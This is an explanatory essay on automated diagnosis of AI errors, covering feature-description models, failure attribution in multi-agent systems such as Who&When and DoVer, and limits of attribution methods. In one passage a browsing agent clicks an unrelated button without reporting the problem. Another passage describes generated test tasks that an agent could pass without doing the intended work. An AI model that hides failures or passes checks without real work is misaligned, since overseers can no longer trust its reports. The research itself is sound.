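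The features belonged to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. For 1,550 features held back from training, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new description matched the label. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can explain itself better than other models can. However, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from similarity in how the two models represent text.

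Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to root-cause analysis. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, then removed it to see whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed. This intervention shows whether the hint caused the answer. They then had explainer models predict the result, including the new answer. An untrained Qwen3-8B was completely right 9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change for only 9 per cent of the questions, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them. A trained copy was right 83 per cent of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B 58 per cent.

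So a model can learn to report an influence on its answers that it would otherwise miss. But the question named the hint, and the model was trained on similar hints, so the experiment doesn't show that it would mention a cause nobody had asked about. Deleting the hint and rerunning the model is also easy, and more reliable than asking the model. Li and colleagues recommend validating such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

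### When the label or the judge is wrong

A low score in this loop can have several causes. Li and colleagues manually examined 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had scored zero. The explainer was plainly wrong in only about 27 per cent of them. In 43.5 per cent, the reference label was vague or wrong, and in 11 per cent the judge had rejected a description that was close enough. The remaining 18 per cent concerned features that were active too rarely to provide enough examples for a description.

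In one case, a feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference label described it as technical terms related to computation. The explainer correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, but scored zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that automatic scores may underestimate their explainer. The descriptions they examined support this, though counting the rare features as failures too would raise the explainer's share to about 45 per cent. They didn't audit high-scoring descriptions in the same way. An explainer that had learned to repeat the labels' mistakes would score well on them, so the scores could overestimate the explainer just as often.

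Kim and colleagues built DECODE to find out where such failures come from. They point out that a low score may mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has no pattern to find. DECODE collects descriptions from three explainers and scores from three metrics, and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature and assigns one of five categories:

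| Category | Source of the problem |
|---|---|
| Well explained | None |
| Missed syntax | The explainer overlooked a surface pattern, such as a shared ending |
| Missed context | The explainer overlooked a shared topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to passages with nothing in common |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily |

The repair depends on the category. A better prompt may help an explainer that overlooked a word ending, but an incoherent split calls for retraining the autoencoder. Researchers label a small number of features, and a classifier extends their labels to the rest, 16,384 in the case study. Software therefore does most of the labelling, but people define each kind of failure. Kim and colleagues kept people in this role because language models would otherwise both write the descriptions and judge them.

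### Reading the record of a failed agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code, and receives the result before choosing the next one. A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents. In Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator makes the plan and sends instructions to other agents, one of which browses the web. When the final answer is wrong, someone has to search a record of up to 130 steps to find the agent and the step responsible. This task is called failure attribution.

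Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by an intervention. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from replacing agent $i$'s action at step $t$ with a correct one and leaving all earlier steps unchanged. The action is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big)=0$$

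If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a system has to find the price of a museum ticket. At step 3 the browsing agent opens last year's price list, and at step 9 the orchestrator accepts the old price without checking the date. Correcting either step would lead to the right answer, so both are decisive errors, and the rule selects step 3. An engineer might still prefer to fix step 9, because a date check would also catch other mistakes.

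Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 systems. Software had assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and the other was Magentic-One. Three experts read the records and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts didn't carry out the intervention in the definition, so each label is a judgment of what would have happened if they had.

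Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the record, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over tests in which GPT-4o did and did not have the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, assembled systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled systems | Step, Magentic-One |
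|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Averaged over both kinds of system, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. The step figure shows little skill, because a random guess is right 19 per cent of the time on records from the assembled systems, which have at most ten steps. On Magentic-One's longest records, all three methods were almost never right. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 didn't consistently do better than GPT-4o.

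The methods' diagnoses were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in Magentic-One, which could help a developer decide what to improve first. But when one agent causes many of the failures, a method can score well on agent accuracy just by naming that agent often. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) left this measure out of their evaluation in *Diagnosing with Insights* for this reason.

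### How much has attribution improved?

Later studies report higher scores, but differences in models, prompts and data make many of them hard to compare. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the record and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions. This raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One failures from 6 to 24 per cent when the model was given the whole record at once and the right answer. The low score in the original study was therefore partly due to the prompt.

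Bi and colleagues' tool, AgentScope, first converts the record into a graph of steps and the dependencies between them. Language models then check the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it or a step that repeats earlier work. AgentScope keeps all the suspected failures until the end, when a model selects the one that best explains the outcome. The next table shows the step accuracy, in per cent, of AgentScope and the step-by-step method without access to the right answer.

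| Model | Method | Who&When, assembled | Who&When, Magentic-One | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 15.1 | 17.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | AgentScope | 28.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Step by step | 25.4 | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Step by step | 34.1 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | AgentScope | 36.5 | 25.9 | 35.0 |

On Who&When, AgentScope clearly helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5.1. With access to the right answer, GPT-4o with AgentScope found the faulty step in 25.9 per cent of the 58 Magentic-One failures. Ma and colleagues had reached 24 per cent, about one failure fewer, with the same version of GPT-4o and a better prompt. Even the simple method's scores vary between studies. Without the right answer, GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on these failures was 8.8 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 17.2 per cent in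 Bi and colleagues'.

The last column, which looks more impressive, shows results on AgentErrata. This dataset consists of 303 runs that succeeded until Bi and colleagues planted a fault in each, so the cause of failure is known. The planted faults come from the same list of ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage over methods without the list. AgentScope also named the right kind of failure in about 45 per cent of these runs, counting a diagnosis as correct if any of the kinds it reported was right.

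Planted faults can also provide training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTracer*, labelled failed runs automatically by planting faults and by replaying runs with changed steps. They used the labels to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

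Diagnosis is difficult partly because benchmarks such as Who&When record what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an agent was working from an outdated document, for example, its output alone might look like careless reasoning. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with complete records and reports that these improve attribution accuracy by up to 76.5 per cent over partial ones.

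Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) report the highest step accuracy in *TrajAudit*, but on a different task: diagnosing 102 failures by agents that fix bugs and add features in large software projects. Most of the record of such a run consists of file listings and code unrelated to the failure. TrajAudit hides this material unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error". It also makes a preliminary guess from the failed software test, then lets a language model reopen hidden parts as needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the annotated step 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for each of the two best earlier methods. With four other models, its accuracy ranged from 40.2 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 55.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

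The model and the task account for part of the difference between the 14 per cent in Who&When and the later 52 per cent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.5 per cent on the coding failures just by reading the whole record at once. Wang and colleagues also kept only failures with a single failed test, because several failed tests might have had separate causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the most steps, but its explanation matched the annotated one in only 45.9 per cent of cases, compared with 52.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

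### Why the annotated causes are uncertain

All the scores on Who&When depend on the experts having marked the right step. Before discussing their labels, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One failures and considered the label uncertain in 14.

In nine of these, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In one run, the browsing agent looked for a page by scrolling, then by using a calendar. Either attempt could have succeeded, so no single step was responsible for the failure. In five cases, two agents were responsible. During the calendar attempt, for example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a nonexistent button, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven cases, some of which also had the other problems, Ma and colleagues found no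 clear error at the marked step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 per cent of the 15 clear cases but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o agreed in 44 and 24 per cent, respectively. The groups are small, and Ma and colleagues had compared the labels with the models' answers, which may have drawn their attention to labels the models contradicted. Still, the results suggest that a better diagnostician could score worse when the labels are doubtful.

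Bi and colleagues describe a related problem. A mistake early in a run may lead to a failed check later and then to a wrong final answer. The experts usually marked the first mistake as the cause, while AgentScope selects the one that best explains the outcome. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain, which counted as wrong. This explains part of its low score, which therefore depends on a convention about which step to call the cause.

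Wang and colleagues did carry out the intervention for a sample of their labels. In 30 runs, they replaced the marked step with a correct one and let the agent continue, and it completed the task every time. This is much better evidence than agreement between experts. They acknowledge that it doesn't show the marked step was the only cause. Correcting a different step might have rescued some of the same runs.

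### Editing a run and resuming it

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, applies the same kind of test automatically and doesn't need a label. GPT-4o divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one whenever the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each attempt, it picks out a step that may be faulty and writes a correction, which can change the plan or an instruction to another agent. DoVer restores the system to its state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times because the agents' choices are partly random.

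A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs and still made almost no progress. It counts as partly validated if they made noticeable progress but fewer than two runs succeeded. All other diagnoses are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the correction. The next table gives the percentages for tasks from two question collections, AssistantBench and GAIA.

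| Tasks | Diagnoses | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (from Who&When) | 72 | 15 | 4 | 14 | 67 |
| GAIA (from Who&When) | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 58 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35 | 13 | 24 | 29 |

After a correction, 17.6 per cent of the runs succeeded on both sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on the easiest GAIA tasks, and 49 per cent on a separate set of mathematics problems.

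In one refuted diagnosis, GPT-4o proposed that the browsing agent had failed a question about a train timetable because it couldn't find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. Without this test, someone reading the diagnosis might have accepted it.

In an inconclusive case, the correction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues diagnosed the missing function themselves by reading through the inconclusive runs. They added it, along with better handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

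A successful run after a correction is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that failed once may succeed on another try. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the final answer at the end of a run, and neither method rescued any of 26 failed tasks. That comparison doesn't show how often the agents would succeed after resuming from the same point without a correction. A sham correction, such as the same instruction in different words, would help measure this. A correction can also compensate for a mistake without removing its cause, for example by suggesting a website that happens to have the answer.

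### Testing the diagnosis on new tasks

DoVer tests whether a change would have fixed one failed run. A developer also needs to know whether the agent will make the same mistake on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this. For each failure, a language model describes the mistake, the condition that triggered it and a possible correction. It then builds new tasks that keep the condition and change everything else, and the same agent attempts them.

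In their example, an agent analyses a table and computes a total but stops before saving the report. A new task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format. If the agent again stops before saving, the mistake has recurred. If it tries to save the file but fails, it has made a different mistake.

Huang and colleagues classify a mistake as the agent's own behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this test:

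| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no new task | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough tests met the standard for recurring behaviour. A developer who redesigned an agent after reading a single failed run could easily be fixing something that wouldn't happen again. The 48 explanations whose mistakes never recurred may still be right about the original run, since the test measures how general a mistake is.

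Recurrence doesn't establish that the proposed condition triggers the mistake either. An agent that often forgets to save files will do so in the new tasks with or without that condition. The standard is also fairly lenient, because one recurrence in several attempts at a task is enough. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake at random in 30 per cent of its runs and attempts each of three new tasks three times. It has a 66 per cent chance of making the mistake at least once on a given task, and therefore a 73 per cent chance of meeting the standard. Running the agent on matching tasks without the proposed trigger would show that the mistake occurs there too.

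The new tasks can be faulty too. Of 1,451 attempts to build one, 349 failed a basic check that a correct solution passes the task and that doing nothing fails it. A reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common defect, which it found in 565 attempts, was that an agent could pass without doing the intended work. Without the review, many diagnoses would have been tested on tasks that didn't measure what they were meant to.

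### Has the interpretation step gone?

In most of these systems, a language model now does the interpreting, and another language model often checks its work. Whether the interpretation can be trusted then depends on the checking model, whose reliability varies. In Li and colleagues' study, a person and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two feature descriptions. They made the same choice in 64 per cent of pairs and directly contradicted each other in only 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 93.3 per cent of sampled explanations. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had matched to failures and rejected 83 per cent of similar but wrong ones.

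These comparisons measure how closely a model's reading of a record matches a person's, but both can misread the same record. Applying a correction and resuming the run provides more independent evidence when ordinary software can check the result, such as by running a program's tests or checking the answer to a mathematics problem. The language model can then be useful even if most of the corrections it proposes are wrong, because the wrong ones fail the check.

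Such a test confirms only that a particular change works. The model's reason for the change can still be wrong. For example, an instruction to check the date might fix the museum task only because it makes the agent search again. When the explanation matters, for instance because a developer will redesign the system around it, someone has to test it separately or trust the model that wrote it.

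## What can automated diagnosis not settle?

A stronger language model would probably get more diagnoses right, but it couldn't identify the cause of an error when its evidence fits more than one. Limits of this kind would apply to any automated method, and a person who takes over from the software sometimes runs into them too. Other limits come from today's methods, and better methods could remove them.

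### Opposite models with the same attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit in principle for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a baseline, which can also be an average over many comparison inputs. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

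Suppose classifier A gives an X-ray the score $2m + h$, where $m$ is 1 if the image has the "P" marker and $h$ measures how hazy the lung looks. Classifier B gives the score $2m + k(h)$, where

$$k(h) = \begin{cases} 3h & \text{if } h \leq 1 \\ 4 - h & \text{if } h > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both classifiers return "pneumonia" for scores above 3.75. They both misdiagnose a healthy patient with marker value $m = 1$ and haze value $h = 2$, because each gives her a score of 4. With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients and SHAP assign 2 to the marker and 2 to the haze for either classifier.

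If the haze falls to 1.5, A's score drops to 3.5, which corrects the error, while B's score rises to 4.5. If the haze rises to 2.5, the opposite happens. A program that has only the attributions must treat both classifiers alike. If it outputs "less haze would correct the error" with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$. Its average accuracy across the two is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

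Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method if the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks easily are. The baseline must also be far enough from the input to leave room for that compensation. The result covers questions about whether a small change would raise the output, whether the model uses a feature it should ignore, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

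The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail for every model, and a trained network might never behave like B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and integrated gradients on eight datasets, and the results were close to random guessing, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions.

The proposed solution is to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model. For A and B, it is enough to run each classifier once with less haze. Harder questions take more computation. One calculation in the paper requires about 20,000 evaluations, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of features. A person reading the same attributions can't do better than a program, and the program can rerun the classifier just as easily.

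*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related theorem for much simpler functions, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make a linear attribution fail. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. On the invented ward, the marker and the scanner's grain could form one group. Grouping them would avoid dividing the score arbitrarily between them, but it wouldn't show which of them the classifier uses.

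### How much one explanation reveals

The raw gradient isn't complete, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient would distinguish A from B, because the slope for haze is 1 in A and −1 in B. However, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that gradients and several other kinds of explanation share a different limitation.

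They start with a set of functions that the model might be. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the ones that give the same prediction as the model for one input, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ the ones that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if

$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation isn't informative if it rules out some functions but those that remain can fit random labels just as well.

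If we know only that a model has a gradient everywhere, the gradient at one input isn't informative, because it gives the slope only at that point and the function can do almost anything a tiny distance away. The same is true of counterfactual explanations. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and neither are anchors, which are simple rules that describe when a prediction holds.

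Explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple or stable. For example, suppose a classifier's score can't change by more than 1 when the input moves by one unit. If a counterfactual has a score of −2, every input less than two units away must also have a negative score, so one counterfactual gives the label for a whole region. Günther and colleagues also suggest explanations that come with a guarantee about nearby inputs.

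These results concern tables of data and what an explanation reveals about the whole function. Diagnosing a single error doesn't require understanding all of it. If painting out the marker changes the healthy patient's diagnosis, the marker affected that diagnosis, however complicated the network is. But explaining her diagnosis doesn't establish whether the same repair would work for the next thousand patients, so the hospital would have to test the repair on a sample of them.

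People often generalize from a single explanation without noticing. Someone who sees one heatmap with a bright corner may assume that the network treats similar images the same way. That may be true, and the heatmap would be informative if it were, but a program that tests a few hundred similar images provides better evidence.

### Two repairs for one error

Running the model again can't always single out a cause either. Suppose the marker and the grain each add 3 to a classifier's score, and the classifier returns "pneumonia" above 5. A program tries every combination on the healthy patient's X-ray:

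| Marker | Grain | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 6 | Pneumonia |
| Removed | Present | 3 | Healthy |
| Present | Removed | 3 | Healthy |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | Healthy |

Removing either the marker or the grain corrects the error, so both meet the definition of a root cause. The results would be the same if the two swapped places in the table, so no calculation based on these results can distinguish between them, even with more data of the same kind.

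If the threshold were 2 instead of 5, removing only the marker or only the grain would leave the diagnosis unchanged, just as correcting one of the five mislabelled cars might not fix an error. A program would have to test combinations of factors, and 20 suspected factors have more than a million combinations. Faster computers and better search methods can ease this practical limit.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, describe the same difficulty with explanations in general. Several very different explanations can be equally good, and methods that offer varied counterfactuals can recommend contradictory actions. Users may then find the explanations confusing or reject them.

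Software can list every smallest set of changes that corrects the error, with the side effects of each and the resources it requires, instead of naming a single cause. A convention can also select a single cause, as in the Who&When benchmark, but the answer then depends partly on the convention.

Neither a person nor a program can find the one true cause in the table. A person may still make a better choice if she knows, for example, that the hospital will replace the scanner next month, but a program given that information could use it too.

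### Who decides what counts as spurious?

Both repairs assume that the marker and the grain shouldn't influence the diagnosis. As with the chest drain, whether that's right depends on what the classifier is for, so it can't be established from the network's weights or training data.

A rule based on correlations can't replace this judgment. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the field by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the label but help a model remove noise from other features. It suggests that a loan model might use age this way.

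Suppose a lung's measured haze is the true haze plus the scanner's exposure setting, and the exposure is unrelated to illness. A classifier that subtracts the exposure recovers the true haze exactly. An attribution method will give the exposure a large score, so a program that flags every influential feature unrelated to the label would report it as a defect, although removing it would make the classifier worse. The same program would not flag the "P", because it is strongly related to the label.

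The hospital could write down its standard in advance, for example that the diagnosis must not change when only the part of the image outside the lungs changes. A program could test this rule on thousands of images and would flag the "P" without a doctor's help. But the rule would miss the grain, which also covers the lungs. It would also forbid the classifier from using the outline of the heart, which can help doctors distinguish pneumonia from fluid caused by heart failure.

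The hospital could add an exception for the heart and a rule about grain. This would still save work, because doctors would make each judgment once instead of for every error. A specification can therefore supply much of the standard, but only for situations its writers foresaw. Its rules can also conflict. If the classifier can meet a target for detecting pneumonia only by using something another rule forbids, the hospital has to decide which rule matters more.

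A language model could draft the specification and suggest how to resolve such conflicts, and its general medical knowledge might be better than the engineers'. But until someone responsible for the decision told it how many false alarms this hospital would accept to avoid a missed case, it would have to guess. A human interpreter has an advantage here only if she knows the purpose or has the authority to set it. An outside engineer with the same files would also have to ask the doctors.

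### Causes that aren't on the list

A method also can't name a cause for which it has no concept, variable or category. Abid and colleagues' concept-based method suggested mountains when snow was missing from its list of concepts, and a causal graph can't identify a faulty rain gauge if it has no variable for the gauge's condition. Any particular gap is a limit only of present methods, because someone can add the missing item, and language models can propose many more candidates than a fixed list contains. But even in principle, no list comes with proof that it is complete.

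Software can check whether a list of possible causes is enough to explain a set of errors. For example, it might neutralise every listed factor at once in 40 misdiagnosed X-rays. If this corrects 31 of them, the listed factors can't fully explain the other nine, and the program should report those as unexplained instead of choosing the closest item on the list. The 31 corrections are less conclusive, because an edit can also remove something that isn't on the list. Painting over the corner of an X-ray, for instance, might remove both a listed "P" and an unlisted date stamp.

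People can look for causes outside the records. A radiographer may remember that the outpatient scanner broke down even if no file mentions it, but an automated system would need a way to ask her. But people are poor at recognising causes they can't see. Afroogh and colleagues warn that radiologists may interpret a highlighted region as diseased tissue when the network is responding to invisible imaging artefacts. Cardozo and colleagues' automatic reader could find traces in heatmaps that aren't obvious to a person, at least for signals it had been trained on.

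### When the photograph isn't enough

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information for a correct answer. The remedy is then to collect other information, because changing the network won't help.

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in dermatoscopy, which uses magnified photographs of the skin to diagnose cancer and other conditions. They trained five kinds of network on five different splits of a public image collection, so that every image was used for testing at least once. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images.

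Shuffling each network's errors among the images, while keeping the number of errors the same, shows how many shared errors chance would produce. In 100,000 rounds of shuffling, there were usually between 0 and 3 images that every network got wrong, and the count never came close to the actual 823. This rules out independent random errors, which were never a likely explanation. The networks could also have acquired the same defects because they had learned from much the same images.

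Cino and colleagues therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists could see patient data but not the recorded diagnoses. The table shows how well their majority diagnoses agreed with the recorded ones, and how well the dermatologists agreed with one another. In both cases, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

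| Measure | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority diagnoses | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
| Agreement with the recorded diagnosis | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of this difficulty. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those labels had been confirmed by examining the tissue under a microscope. The dermatologists' difficulties also make it less likely that a shared training defect alone caused the networks to fail.

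The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the control group contained only images that were easy for every network. A random sample of images would have been a fairer control. The groups also contained different proportions of each disease, but the dermatologists did worse on the difficult images within every disease.

The photographs may not fully explain the errors either. The dermatologists identified 31 of the 58 melanomas (53 per cent) that all the networks had missed. They also diagnosed melanoma in about 35 per cent of the other difficult lesions, so some of these successes came from their readiness to suspect cancer. But the higher rate among the missed melanomas suggests that the image or the patient data sometimes contained evidence that the networks didn't use.

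In their abstract, Cino and colleagues call image quality "a primary driver" of the failures. That seems too strong, because the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor, and the study left low-quality images out of its analysis. The paper's conclusion leaves the reason for the shared errors open. Running the networks on a sharper photograph of the same lesion would test whether the first photograph caused the error.

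Software can already do part of this work. A program that measured blur could exclude 61 per cent of the poor images, but it would also discard 26 per cent of the good ones. A threshold that rejected more images would exclude 83 per cent of the poor ones and 37 per cent of the good ones. Better image-quality software could reduce the number of good images lost, but even a perfect photograph may not show what a tissue sample would.

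On the difficult images, human experts did barely better than chance, so asking one to interpret the error from the photograph would rarely help. A dermatologist's advantage is that she can get more information by examining the patient and ordering a biopsy. A program could also recommend a biopsy when it detects that a photograph is inconclusive.

### The case against explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers, argue that explanations have deeper problems than these individual limits. They describe explainable AI as resting on two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. Many of these concern whether explanations help users trust a system, but three of the arguments also apply to diagnosis.

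In one of the paradoxes, Afroogh and colleagues conclude that using a surrogate model to explain another model is self-defeating. If the surrogate matches the original completely and faithfully, the original was already understandable and needed no surrogate. If it doesn't match, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

This argument leaves out explanations that are incomplete but sufficient for a purpose. "The marker caused this misdiagnosis" omits nearly everything the network does, but the hospital can test it without a third model, by painting out the marker and running the original network again. The regress starts only if the sole way to check an explanation is with another explanation.

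The other paradox is that explanations simple enough for people to understand misrepresent the model. Automation offers a partial answer, because a program can work with a faithful explanation that is too complicated for people and give them only the proposed repair and its test results, so they would need to understand the test but not the network.

The third argument is harder to answer. Dembinsky and colleagues had noted that an explanation may look strange because of a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and Afroogh and colleagues add that the test of the explanation may be at fault too. They cite a network that chose scanning procedures for neurology patients. Deleting the words highlighted by integrated gradients made the network much less accurate, so the explanations passed a deletion test. But experts found that the highlighted words often left out the decisive medical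 information. The network might have relied on the wrong words, or the explanation might have captured only some of the words it used.

Tests with planted causes can distinguish some of these possibilities, but not for a network whose defects are unknown. In that case, the hospital can only treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test the repair it suggests. Afroogh and colleagues allow for this use when they describe attributions as hints for generating hypotheses. They also exclude debugging from their main target and say that explanation tools have been useful to developers.

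Defenders can therefore reply that the critique mostly concerns explanations meant to reassure users, while a diagnosis only has to lead to a repair that works. This is a good answer for methods that test their diagnoses, but a weaker one for feature attributions, which clearly exposed only one of the four defects that Adebayo and colleagues planted.

The critique doesn't support leaving the interpretation to people either. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI model with explanations assisted them, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

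Afroogh and colleagues propose instead that experts verify a system's outputs and certify its performance, much as doctors used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. These checks could stop the invented hospital from using a classifier that misdiagnoses healthy people on the ward, but they wouldn't show whether the hospital should crop the images, collect new ones or replace the scanner.
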